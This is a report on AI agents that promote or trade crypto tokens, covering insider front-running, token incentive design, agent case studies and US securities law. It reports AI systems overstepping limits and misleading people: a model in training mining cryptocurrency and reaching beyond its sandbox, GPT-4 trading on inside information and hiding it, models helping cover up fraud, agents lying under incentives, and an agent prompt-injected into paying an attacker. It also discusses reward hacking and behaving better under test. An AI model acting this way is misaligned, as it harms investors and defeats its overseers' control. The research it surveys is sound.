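An operator who sees an agent's posts before they go out can trade on them. When Truth Terminal briefly endorsed the coin Russell, the coin's price rose 30% within hours. Anyone who had known about the endorsement in advance could have bought first and sold to the people who reacted to it.

An agent that trades with pooled money creates a similar opportunity. Suppose the agent is about to spend $10,000 in the pool from the earlier example, which holds $100,000 and 100 million tokens. Ignoring fees, it should get 9.09 million tokens. An insider who knows this spends $10,000 first and gets those tokens instead. The agent then pays a higher price and gets only 7.58 million. The insider immediately sells for $11,803, a profit of $1,803. Traders call this a sandwich attack, because the insider trades just before and just after the victim.

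Publishing the strategy would remove the insider's advantage, but then anyone could make the same attack. In *The CoinAlg Bind*, Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this dilemma for collective investment algorithms, or CoinAlgs, which are trading strategies shared by a community of investors. They call a CoinAlg private if public information isn't enough to predict its trades, and unfair if an insider can extract more money from those trades than an outsider can. They prove that unfairness requires privacy, since an insider has no edge if everyone can make the same predictions. Privacy doesn't always lead to unfairness, because some private information doesn't help a trader make money.

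Openness, on the other hand, costs money. A transparent fund can try to protect itself by refusing to buy if the price has moved past a set limit. Fábrega and colleagues show that this works perfectly if the fund trades only once. Over many trades, however, an attacker can keep pushing the price past the limit, so that the fund's orders fail, until the fund accepts a looser limit and gives up part of its profit. Blocking the orders costs the attacker money too, so the threat is credible only if the attacker has committed to it in advance, for example through a smart contract.

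To estimate the losses, Fábrega and colleagues simulated a fund on about 14 months of real data from Uniswap. They gave the fund perfect knowledge of future prices and ran it against an attacker under 3,072 combinations of conditions, and the attacker reduced its profit in all of them. In one run with a transparent fund, sandwich attacks took 27.6% of the profit, and an attacker who copied each trade one block earlier captured nearly all of it. They then made the fund private, except for a leak that told the attacker about two minutes ahead whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale. The leak still cost the fund 17.8% of its profit.

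No real fund knows future prices, so these percentages don't measure what any agent's investors have lost. Trades that barely move the price are safe from sandwich attacks because the attacker's fees exceed the gain. But agent tokens often trade in small pools, where even a modest purchase moves the price a lot. The attack only requires the victim's trades to be predictable, so it can work even against a bad trader.

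Conventional finance allows secret strategies and relies on investor-protection law to restrain insiders. Crypto funds mostly keep their strategies secret without that legal protection. All seven of the AI-powered projects that Fábrega and colleagues list, including ai16z and Truth Terminal, kept their methods private. Allen and colleagues expect crypto funds to stay secretive because openness would reduce their profits.

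Fábrega and colleagues suggest some partial defences. Trusted hardware could add secret random delays to a fund's trades, so that insiders wouldn't know exactly when to act. A smart contract could also pay a bounty to anyone who proves a leak by predicting trades. If each trade were equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, the proof they suggest would require 128 correct predictions in a row, which nobody could manage by luck.

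Neither defence would do much about promotional posts, because an operator who approves each post knows what it contains and when it will appear, and could trade before it does. A more direct remedy would be for the operator to stop trading any coin the agent discusses, but holders would struggle to check this if the operator could use wallets they don't know about.

### Can a shared token align everyone?

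Supporters of agent tokens argue that the token solves the conflict of interest. *Virtuals*, an entry in the Ethereum website's list of applications, describes tokenised agents as offering "aligned incentives among creators, investors, and agents". If the operator, the agent's treasury and the public own the same token, they all gain when its price rises. Companies give managers shares for much the same reason.

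Owning part of a token's supply gives the operator some reason to protect its price, but the operator bears only its share of any loss. Suppose an operator owns 15% of a token and receives a private offer of $50,000 to have the agent promote a rival coin, which would reduce the total value of the operator's token by $200,000. The operator would lose $30,000 on its stake and still come out $20,000 ahead, while the other holders would lose $170,000. In this example, the operator would need to own more than 25% of the supply to have a financial reason to refuse, but a larger stake also gives it more tokens to sell to everyone else.

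Vesting, a delay before insiders may sell, addresses that second danger. It prevents them from selling everything in the first weeks of excitement and gives them some reason to care about the price a year later. Jensen and Meckling would call it a bonding cost. But insiders who received their tokens free can't lose money on them. Suppose they get tokens worth $1 million and the price falls 93%, about as far as agent tokens fell from their peaks, before they can sell. They still have up to $70,000, all of it profit, while a member of the public who paid $1,000 at the starting price has $70.

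In Virtuals' Unicorn launches, the team is allocated 50% of the supply, according to Datawallet. Half of that is subject to the lock described earlier. The other half is sold through automated limit orders, which sell when the price reaches a set level. These orders reward the team for raising the price but not for keeping it up, and the buyers are the holders the design is supposed to protect.

Unicorn's tax on purchases does more for holders. It starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point a minute until it reaches 1%, so a sniper who spends $1,000 at the opening gets about $10 worth of tokens. Blockworks reports that the proceeds go towards buying and destroying the agent's token, so money from the fastest traders helps to support the price for other holders.

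Operators may also be able to choose their own restrictions. According to the crypto exchange MEXC, projects can customise their vesting terms under Titan, another Virtuals launch model. A long lock could then be a useful signal, since an operator planning a quick exit wouldn't choose one. But Titan requires a valuation of at least $50 million and only $500,000 worth of VIRTUAL in the liquidity pool, so a token could launch with VIRTUAL worth only 1% of its valuation. Insiders free to sell early could take most of that VIRTUAL by selling a small part of the token's supply.

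Vesting doesn't restrict fee income, so an operator whose tokens are locked for a year can still collect trading fees during that time. To align the parties' interests, the fee would have to depend on how holders do. Yu and colleagues list several possibilities, including a performance fee with a high-water mark, which pays a manager only for gains above the fund's previous peak. With a 20% fee, a manager who raised a fund from $1 million to $1.5 million would receive $100,000. If the fund then fell to $500,000 and recovered to $1.5 million, the manager would get nothing more. An operator charging a 1% trading fee would collect it during the rise, the fall and the recovery.

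A performance fee requires a fund whose assets can be valued, and most meme coins have no such fund. If an agent sells services, its operator can use some of the revenue to buy back tokens. Blockworks reports that 30% of job fees on Virtuals go to buying the agent's token and 60% to the agent's team. Agents on Virtuals had earned $4.08 million by October 2026. If that split had applied to all of it, about $1.2 million would have gone to buying tokens across the whole platform. Coin Bureau adds that it's unclear from public data whether agents make a profit after operating costs. Buybacks therefore connect an agent's work to its token, but so far agents haven't done much paid work.

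### The agent and its operator

An operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee, since it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. The agent also doesn't need a salary. But *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the classic problems of delegation still apply to AI agents.

An operator may not know what an agent can do before deploying it, or be able to check its work properly afterwards. The operator can record everything the agent reads and writes, which it couldn't do with a person, but *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that monitoring is expensive and that even access to a model's internal states wouldn't reliably reveal its intentions.

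Kolt's other concern is discretion. He discusses an agent told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. Under the common law, a human delegate should fill such gaps by reasonably interpreting what the principal wants, and sometimes by asking. An AI agent may instead pursue the part of the goal that is easy to measure. Kolt's example is an agent that runs an online business at a profit by ethically dubious means.

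An operator may also know that insiders are about to sell and leave this out of the agent's prompt. The agent could then write enthusiastic posts that mislead buyers without having any information that would reveal this.

An agent's loyalty to its operator does not protect holders. Kolt wants to adapt the legal duty of loyalty for AI, but that duty is owed to the principal, which here is the operator. If the operator wants to sell at a high price, a loyal agent will help to find buyers. Under this arrangement, the agent owes holders nothing unless someone adds a duty to them as well.

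### What could an agent's "own" interest be?

People who say that an agent acted in its own interest may mean only that it followed its instructions, as Truth Terminal did when it kept posting. A model given the prompt "you want to become rich" will write posts about wanting money, but those posts are little evidence of what it would do without that prompt.

An agent could also acquire an interest through training. Developers reward a model for some outputs over others, and the model may acquire habits they didn't intend. Marino and Juels discuss reward hacking, in which an AI achieves a specified objective through a shortcut its developers overlooked and wouldn't have wanted. In their example, an agent whose objective is to maximise retweets on X learns that the best way is to be a toxic troll. They expect crypto to become a frequent target of reward hacking because it offers a shortcut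 to so many objectives. An agent can use it to raise capital, buy things or hire people.

Finally, an agent may want money as a means to something else, which Marino and Juels call an instrumental goal. Almost any task is easier with more resources, so agents with very different final goals may all try to acquire them. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a website online, and the server costs $500 a month. The agent might launch a token to pay the bill, even though nobody had mentioned tokens and it didn't want wealth for its own sake.

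Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent that holds crypto to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent, perhaps because it is misaligned, launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract and defrauds the people who join. If the contract has no off switch, it can keep attracting victims after the operator shuts the agent down.

This case is closer to reward hacking than to an instrumental goal, since the assignment was to get more crypto. The problem was that the operator left out "without defrauding anyone", which most people would think too obvious to mention. A well-trained agent should think so too. But a dishonest operator might also write "however it sees fit" to get a fraud without asking for one, so the same instruction and scheme could come from either a careless operator or a dishonest one.

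### Three explanations of a harmful launch

When an agent's token harms its buyers, the operator may have wanted the launch and used the agent as a tool. The operator may instead have wanted a legitimate result and been appalled by how the agent got it. Or the agent may have been pursuing an aim the operator never gave it. Marino and Juels would call the first case misuse and the other two misalignment.

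| | Likely evidence in the logs | If the operator forbids tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful agent, self-interested operator | A request to launch or promote the token, or a person's signature on the transaction | The agent stops, though this operator has no wish to forbid them |
| Operator's goal, unwelcome means | A broad goal, such as covering costs, and the agent's own choice of a token | The agent stops or looks for another way |
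| Agent with aims of its own | Steps that serve no instruction, perhaps with attempts to hide them | The agent may try again in secret |

What happens to the proceeds can also help show whether the operator wanted the launch. An operator who moves them to a private wallet probably had no strong objection, while one who promptly stops the agent and refunds buyers is more believable when claiming to have been surprised. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because saying "the AI decided" helps promote the token while its price is rising and helps the operator avoid blame after it has fallen.

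The best test would be to rerun the same agent under changed conditions. If it stops launching tokens once somebody else pays its server bill, it was probably launching them to cover that bill. If it launches them only when the proceeds go to a wallet it controls, even though its instructions never mention that wallet, it is more plausible that the agent has an aim of its own. Researchers would need the original model, prompts and memory, which operators rarely publish, and they would need many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. An agent that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

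On the available evidence, human self-interest explains more of the known cases than agent misbehavior does. If the allegations about ai16z are true, insiders sold tokens while advertising an AI manager that wasn't managing the fund. Even by its co-founder's account, Zerebro did roughly what its operators had equipped it to do. If the claims in the lawsuit against those operators are true, there was no autonomous agent.

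Truth Terminal comes closer to an agent using means its operator didn't want, since Ayrey complained about it promoting coins. But traders had coaxed it into doing so, and Ayrey himself had asked it about GOAT. The PARADOX loop doesn't fit any of the three explanations. It fits better in Marino and Juels's separate category of error.

Truth Terminal's pitch to Andreessen for a token is the best available evidence that an agent had an aim of its own. But Truth Terminal hardly mentioned the idea again, and an agent that really wanted a token would probably have kept bringing it up.

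## What have agents done with money without being told to?

The strongest evidence that an agent will seek money without being told to comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, where a model in training used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The model did not issue a token or try to sell anything. On Moltbook, agents posted more than a million token transactions, but many of those agents were following a routine their operators had set up. In experiments, models often behave worse than usual under financial pressure, but the researchers created that pressure.

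### A model that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the Alibaba researchers' paper on ROME, describes the incident in its safety section. ROME is a model that carries out tasks such as writing and repairing software. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. During these attempts, ROME ran real commands inside a sandbox that should have kept it away from other systems.

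The training team learned of the problem from the company's firewall, which flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. These included attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do work for a blockchain in return for new coins. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times over several training runs.

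The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was running code, and the logs showed that the model had started the relevant steps itself. In one episode it opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. It also diverted processors from training to mining. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

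Of the real cases, this one has the strongest evidence against a human instruction. The investigators had the prompts and the logs, and they had no obvious reason to want the mining, which used computing power they were paying for.

The team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a malicious file in one of them could also have led the model to mine. The researchers knew of this danger, since they later planted such files to test the model, but they don't mention looking for any in their account of the incident. They also don't give the amount mined, the coin or the address that would have received it.

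The wallet address matters most. If the model had created the wallet for itself, mining into it would look like an attempt to acquire money. If the address came from a downloaded program or from text the model had memorised, the coins would have gone to a stranger.

The researchers call the episodes "instrumental side effects" of training, which suggests that mining helped the model to do something else. But they describe no attempt to spend the coins, and they say the tasks didn't need them. A more mundane explanation is that a model trying out huge numbers of commands will sometimes reproduce a familiar sequence, and instructions for mining are easy to find online. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened its network connections in order to mine, but *Let It Flow* reports the connection and the mining separately and doesn't say that one was done for the other.

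In response, Alibaba added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a chance to finish a code edit faster by changing protected system files. It then produced examples of the same tasks done safely and trained the model further on those.

Only Alibaba lost anything in this incident. Mining cryptocurrency requires no buyers or followers, so the case is weak evidence about whether a model would launch a coin and persuade people to buy it.

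### How much of Moltbook was about money

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and tokens soon became one of its main subjects. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) classified 18% of the posts they analysed as being about token minting, market analysis or trading for profit.

The researchers started with 122,438 posts made by 4 February and kept the 106,136 English posts with titles longer than one word. Software sorted the titles into 150 groups by meaning. Two of the researchers labelled each group based on its typical words and some sample posts, then merged the groups into six themes. The money theme had 19,121 posts, fewer than consciousness and identity (31%) or code and infrastructure (22%). *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites an earlier count in which crypto activity made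 up 19.3% of content in the site's first three days.

The 18% is based on the topics of titles, so it doesn't measure what agents did. It could include both a comment on the price of Bitcoin and an announcement of a new coin.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026), which is based on the posts themselves, gives a much higher figure. It found that 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts made between 27 January and 29 March were token operations, mostly under a scheme called MBC-20. An agent posts one line of code that names a token and an amount, such as 100 CLAW. An outside website reads the post and credits the tokens to the agent's account, and an agent that links a wallet can later claim them on the Base network. This is called "minting", but it gives the agent some of a token that somebody has already set up, so most of these posts did not create a new coin.

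The dates explain much of the gap between the two figures. Token operations peaked on 9 February, when they made up 96% of the day's 371,221 posts. Li and colleagues' data ends five days before that. Only 10.6% of ordinary conversational posts were about crypto and finance.

Fewer than 4% of accounts both minted and conversed. If agents had been persuading one another to mint, we would expect more accounts to have done both. Ayan reports that outside developers introduced the scheme and that it spread as operators configured their agents to join.

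### Which tokens came out of Moltbook

Ayan found at least 29 token symbols in the minting posts. The most common were CLAW, GPT, MOLT, HACKAI and MBC20. Agents could also start new tokens by posting a command to a launchpad such as Clawnch. The Defiant reported that Clawnch had launched more than 8,600 tokens by 3 February. Agents had earned over $1.3 million in fees from these tokens, an average of about $150 per token.

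The total has since grown a great deal. Base's *Clawnch Plugin*, a page of technical documentation, describes an index of about 140,000 tokens, although the index also covers several sources other than Moltbook.

Some of the best-known coins of those weeks did not come from the agents they referred to. CLAWD, the most traded token on Clanker on 3 February, referred to an agent built by Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had deployed the token. A stranger had deployed it and directed all the trading fees to the agent. This followed the same pattern as GOAT, except that the agent received a steady income as well as publicity.

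In other cases, the agent's posts did promote a coin. Li and colleagues quote a post that asked for upvotes so that fees from a token called CUPIDO could buy the agent's owner a girlfriend. Either the agent or its owner could have come up with this idea.

### How far people steered the accounts

Li and colleagues interpret the agents' posts about money as a survival strategy. One agent wrote, "I want to be the first agent to pay my own server bills," and the researchers conclude that agents' drive to gather resources emerged without anyone programming it. The post is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model playing an AI agent on a site for AI agents could be expected to write about server bills, and its operator may have put the ambition into its instructions. The researchers concede that the agents may not have been fully autonomous.

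Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a separate study, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents built with OpenClaw wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so one that posts without prompting should do so fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length:

irregularity = standard deviation of gaps ÷ mean gap

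Li scored accounts by how irregularly they posted, and classed those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. An agent that posts every four hours scores close to zero, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The first account to promote crypto, on 29 January, posted irregularly.

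These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals. Yet these accounts typically went less than four minutes between actions, far too often for a person to have directed each one. Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent acted independently either, because its operator can tell it to advertise a coin every four hours.

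Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which the site required every agent to log in again. Li draws opposite conclusions from the shutdown, writing in one part of the paper that the irregular accounts came back first because people were running them, and in another that the regular accounts came back first because they needed nobody's help.

The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, an average of 88 each. A security flaw also let people post as any agent. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same line of CLAW minting code posted 2,411 times under 136 names. The repetition is weak evidence of common control, since everyone who claims the same amount of CLAW must post the same line. But the most active crypto accounts, including HK_CLAW_Minter, belonged to groups that appeared to be under common control.

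Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents act without being told to, despite its size. Some agents may have read about minting on the site and joined in without their operators' knowledge, much as Aethernet and Clanker triggered each other in the PARADOX loop. They could be identified only from their individual logs.

### The $441,000 tip

Lobstar Wilde, which is better documented than any single agent on Moltbook, gave money away without being told to. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, launched the agent on 20 February 2026 with $50,000 worth of SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. He also gave it an account on X, and said he focused on giving it desires and autonomy rather than telling it what not to do.

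Strangers soon created a coin called LOBSTAR and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, which also received the trading fees. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* says the agent issued the coin itself, but SolanaFloor's more detailed account is more convincing.

The agent began regularly sending a few tokens, usually with an insult, to people who asked for help. One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or about $320, for treatment. The agent meant to send roughly that much in LOBSTAR but sent everything it had, about 53 million tokens with a nominal value of $441,000.

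Other accounts give different figures. The agent posted that it had meant to send $4, probably confusing dollars with SOL, and ForkLog quotes it as saying the gift was worth a quarter of a million dollars. Marino and Juels describe a $100 tip that became $450,000 and raised the price of SOL by 32%. The rise was presumably in LOBSTAR, the token the agent sent, since a transfer of this size would hardly affect a currency as large as SOL.

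The recipient sold within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got $40,000. That is low even for a shallow pool. CryptoRank puts the pool's liquidity at $300,000, a figure that usually counts both sides, so it would have held about $150,000 in SOL. By the constant-product rule, and ignoring fees, the sale should have brought in

$150,000 × $441,000 ÷ ($150,000 + $441,000) = about $112,000

The pool may have been smaller when he sold, or other holders may have seen the transfer and sold first. On either figure, the agent could not have sold its tokens for $441,000, so it gave away much less than the headlines suggested.

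Pash later published a technical explanation. The agent's session had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long, and the crash stopped the software from saving a summary of recent events. After the restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes but no record that it already owned 5% of the supply. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed they all came from the new purchase.

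A user on X suggested instead that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number in the raw data. Pash's version better explains why the transfer emptied the wallet, which would be a strange coincidence if the agent had only misplaced a decimal point. Either way, the agent made a mistake, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats the transfer as a malfunction.

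CryptoRank raises the possibility that somebody staged the mistake to publicise the coin. There was a financial motive to do so. People traded about $42 million of LOBSTAR in the 24 hours after the mistake, and its market capitalisation reached about $13 million. At pump.fun's rates, that much trading earns a coin's creator at least $21,000, and up to $399,000 if all of it falls in the band with the highest rate. By the end of the weekend, the agent's wallet was back above $300,000.

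But the profit doesn't show whether the transfer was an accident or a stunt. CryptoRank offers no evidence that Pash knew the recipient, and a crash caused by an overlong tool name would be a mundane thing to invent. The logs or proof of who owned the receiving wallet could settle the question.

After the accident, the agent began paying people about $500 in tokens for tasks such as writing a poem or visiting a landmark. This kept people talking about a coin whose fees it collected. Pash had told the agent to get rich, so it was pursuing his goal even if it came up with the idea itself.

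Other agents have lost money because outsiders gave them instructions. Marino and Juels cite AIxbt, a popular agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of ETH, Ethereum's currency. The attacker, not AIxbt's operator, had ordered the payment by inserting commands into the agent's system.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

Agents would have more reason to seek money if they had to pay for their own computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

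expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could do this for long. One agent they describe published more than 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200, or 10 cents a post. Their low figure for the cost of running one recent model is a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. At that rate the blogging agent might just have broken even, before paying for tools and failures.

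Issuing a token takes much less effort than writing 2,000 posts. An agent can launch a Clawnch token with a single post, and the average token's $150 in fees would cover about six days at a dollar an hour. Most launches probably earned far less than that, but an agent can make many of them.

### What experiments have tested

Researchers know every instruction the model received in an experiment, which they don't on Moltbook. In the best-known early example, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-4, under pressure from its managers in a simulation, traded on inside information and then hid that it had done so. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion by a long-running agent, cites this result as background, along with later work by Lynch and colleagues showing how much the wording of a task can matter. When Lynch's team reversed the stated consequence of a labelling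 task, one model's rate of mislabelling fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) compared the choices of ten models under normal conditions and under economic desperation. Desperation raised the rate of harmful choices by an average of 14.83 percentage points. The rise was 6.90 points for Mistral-Small, 7.95 for Qwen3-8B, and 10.80 and 12.44 for two of Google's Gemma models.

All ten models changed in the same direction under economic stress. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance that all ten would agree is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. *MemeEconomy* concludes that models trained to behave well generally respond to economic stress this way. Ten models are a small sample for such a broad claim, but they are enough to show that the problem isn't limited to one company's models. The Gemma models also made many harmful choices without any pressure.

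This result is directly relevant to agents that have to cover their own costs. An operator who tells an agent that it will shut down unless it earns $500 this month creates something like the desperation condition, perhaps unintentionally. This makes harmful behavior more likely even though the operator didn't ask for it.

Other experiments give the model a reason to deceive someone. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) places an agent between a company and a customer who is entitled to something the company would rather not provide. The researchers first check that the model knows the truth, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying. In one version the agent has only a business incentive to favour the company, and in another it is ordered to deny the entitlement and make up a reason. Comparing the two versions separates lies the model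 tells without being told to from lies it tells under orders. Nobody has managed to separate the two in the posts of a real token-promoting agent.

*DecepEval* (2026) extends this approach to more than 1,500 cases. It borrows from theories of human fraud and varies pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. An agent with its own token and a large following could easily face all four at once.

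Business simulations leave the model more freedom. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending-machine company, and in a later version several such companies compete for the same customers. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has six agents run two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Each agent is told to maximise its own net income, and a run can involve thousands of actions per firm. To study misconduct, the researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed the model that ran the rival roaster. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that proposed it and the rival. Testing one agent alone could therefore miss schemes that need a willing partner, such as coordinated promotion of a coin.

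Some experiments test obedience. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) told 16 models to protect a company's profits, then instructed them to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve complied at least half the time, and seven of those complied every time. The four that resisted were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The compliant models were not acting to get money for themselves, but they could be useful to an operator who wanted help with a dishonest token.

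It is clearer in these experiments than in the real cases that nobody explicitly told the model to cheat, except in experiments designed to test such an order. But the researchers always supplied a profit goal, an incentive or a threat, so the results can't show that a model would seek money without one.

No published experiment appears to have given a model the chance to issue a token and recorded whether it did. Existing tests of crypto skills measure whether a model can do a task when asked, not whether it would do it unprompted. Marino and Juels mention a benchmark of blockchain tasks, as well as self-replication tests that check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

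## Is an agent's token a security under US law?

Most agent tokens are probably not securities as the SEC now interprets the law, because most are meme coins whose issuers promise buyers little more than publicity. A token probably is a security when an operator raises money by promising that an agent will invest it or build a business with it. The law is least settled when the agent made the promise without anyone's approval.

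### What follows if a token is a security

Under section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who sells securities to the public must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. Registration requires a detailed account of the business, its finances and the people who run it. Olshan's *SEC Issues Helpful Guidance Regarding Its Treatment of Crypto Assets* (2026) mentions one exemption, Regulation D, which issuers mostly use to sell to wealthy investors. A pump.fun launch falls far short of the requirements for both registration and Regulation D.

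Section 12(a)(1) of the same law lets buyers sue a person who sold them an unregistered security, without having to prove that the seller lied. A buyer who still has the security can return it for the purchase price plus interest, and one who has sold it can claim damages. Someone who paid $10,000 for tokens now worth $1,000 could get the $10,000 back, if the seller can pay. But the deadline to sue is generally one year from the violation, so many people who bought agent tokens in the boom of late 2024 are probably too late.

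The buyer also has to identify a seller, but someone who buys from a bonding curve or a liquidity pool is trading with a program. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that people who urge others to buy in order to benefit financially themselves can count as sellers. That might cover an operator whose agent advertises the token.

If a token is not a security, its buyers have none of these rights and must rely on other laws. The ai16z claims, for example, were based largely on consumer law.

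### The Howey test

The Securities Act lists many kinds of security, including stocks, bonds and "investment contracts". Crypto disputes usually concern investment contracts, which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. The promoters in *Howey* sold small plots of a Florida citrus grove, along with contracts to tend the trees and sell the fruit. Land alone is not a security, but the Court held that the land and service contracts together were an investment contract, because the buyers were paying for a share of the profits from someone else's farming.

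Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people (1) invest money (2) in a common enterprise (3) with a reasonable expectation of profits from the efforts of others. All three elements are required.

The **investment of money** can be made in crypto, goods or services. Tokens that an issuer gives away generally don't meet this element because the recipient gives nothing in return. The SEC and CFTC add that this reasoning doesn't cover tokens given in exchange for a service, such as reposting the issuer's posts. An issuer that sends an agent unrequested tokens as a gift is therefore in a safer position than one that pays the agent in tokens for an endorsement.

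Courts recognise several versions of the **common enterprise** element. Horizontal commonality means investors pool their money and share profits and losses in proportion to what they put in. Under strict vertical commonality, the promoter's fortunes rise and fall with the investor's. Broad vertical commonality requires only that the investor's results depend on the promoter's skill. Federal appeals courts disagree about which versions are enough, and the Supreme Court has declined to settle the matter, according to *Cryptocurrencies NFTS and the Expanding Definition of Investment Contract* (2025). The SEC used to argue that a common enterprise wasn't a separate requirement, but it dropped that position in March 2026.

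Courts decide whether profits would come from the efforts of others by asking whether people other than the investor make the "essential managerial efforts" that determine whether the enterprise succeeds. Clerical and technical tasks don't count, even if the enterprise couldn't run without them.

Courts look at the economic reality of a deal rather than its label, so calling a token a meme coin or a joke does not settle whether it is a security. They have found investment contracts in sales of whisky, chinchillas and live beavers.

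### Why the SEC excludes most meme coins

On 27 February 2025, SEC staff said that typical meme coins are not securities. The staff reasoned that buyers' money is not pooled to develop anything and that any profit comes from speculation and market sentiment. In their view, a promoter who mainly hypes a coin on social media and gets it listed on trading platforms is unlikely to contribute enough managerial effort to make it a security. Most of what a promotional agent does fits this description, so posting about a coin, however often, would probably not make it a security on this view.

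SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who led the agency's crypto task force, told Axios in *Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins* (2025) that the agency took the question of whether meme coins are securities off its agenda partly because of its workload.

Another commissioner, Caroline Crenshaw, published a dissent the same day titled "What Does it Meme?" (Nelson Mullins, *Trading Doges Without the SEC Barking*). She called the guidance an "incomplete, unsupported view of the law" that put a whole category of products outside the SEC's reach (Regulatory Compliance Watch, *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw assails new agency guidance on meme coins*). She also complained that the staff had offered "no clear definition" of a meme coin (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and worried that issuers would use the guidance as a loophole (Charltons Quantum, *United States SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw Criticises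 Division of Corporation Finance’s Statement*).

SEC staff described meme coins partly by the absence of managerial effort, so their conclusion that meme coins involve none is close to true by definition. That conclusion has little bearing on a meme-themed coin with a working agent behind it. The staff left room for such cases, warning that calling a disguised security a meme coin would not protect it and that each coin must be analyzed on its own facts. Their statement had no legal force.

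The commissioners themselves took a position on 17 March 2026, in the release they issued with the CFTC. It sorts crypto assets into five categories:

| Category | Main source of value | Examples | Is it a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Use in a working blockchain system | Bitcoin, SOL, Dogecoin | No |
| Digital collectible | Artistic, social or entertainment appeal | CryptoPunks, the meme coin WIF | No |
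| Digital tool | A practical function, such as a ticket or membership | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
| Stablecoin | A link to another asset, such as the dollar | Tokens designed for dollar payments | Depends on its design |
| Digital security | The same rights as a share, bond or other security | A share recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

Most agent tokens would be digital collectibles, since the SEC and CFTC put meme coins in that category. A token that people spend to use an agent's services might be a digital tool. But none of the first three categories includes tokens that give holders a right to the income, profits or assets of a business, so a token that holders can redeem for part of an agent's treasury doesn't fit any of them.

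Creator fees alone don't make a token a security. The agencies note that creators of many digital collectibles earn a royalty on every resale, which doesn't make the collectibles securities because holders get no share of it. The same reasoning should apply to the trading fees that pump.fun pays a coin's creator.

The release carries more weight than the staff statement, but it doesn't bind judges. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* (2026) points out that since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts must interpret laws without deferring to an agency. State regulators can also disagree with the release. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) warns that a future SEC could change the interpretation.

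### When a promise creates an investment contract

A token that is not a security can still be sold under an investment contract, as the land in SEC v. Howey was. The SEC and CFTC say this happens when an issuer persuades people to invest in a common enterprise by promising essential managerial efforts that they could reasonably expect to profit from.

The promise must come from the issuer or from someone acting on its behalf. Buyers can't reasonably rely on promises made by unconnected fans unless the issuer authorised or colluded in them.

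An operator's statements about its plans must reach buyers before or at the time of a token sale to affect that sale's legal status. If an operator sells tokens on Monday and announces a business plan on Tuesday, the plan doesn't change the status of Monday's sales, although it may affect later ones.

Buyers can expect to find real commitments on a project's website, in its white paper and on the official social media account it regularly uses, so statements there count for more than a stray remark elsewhere.

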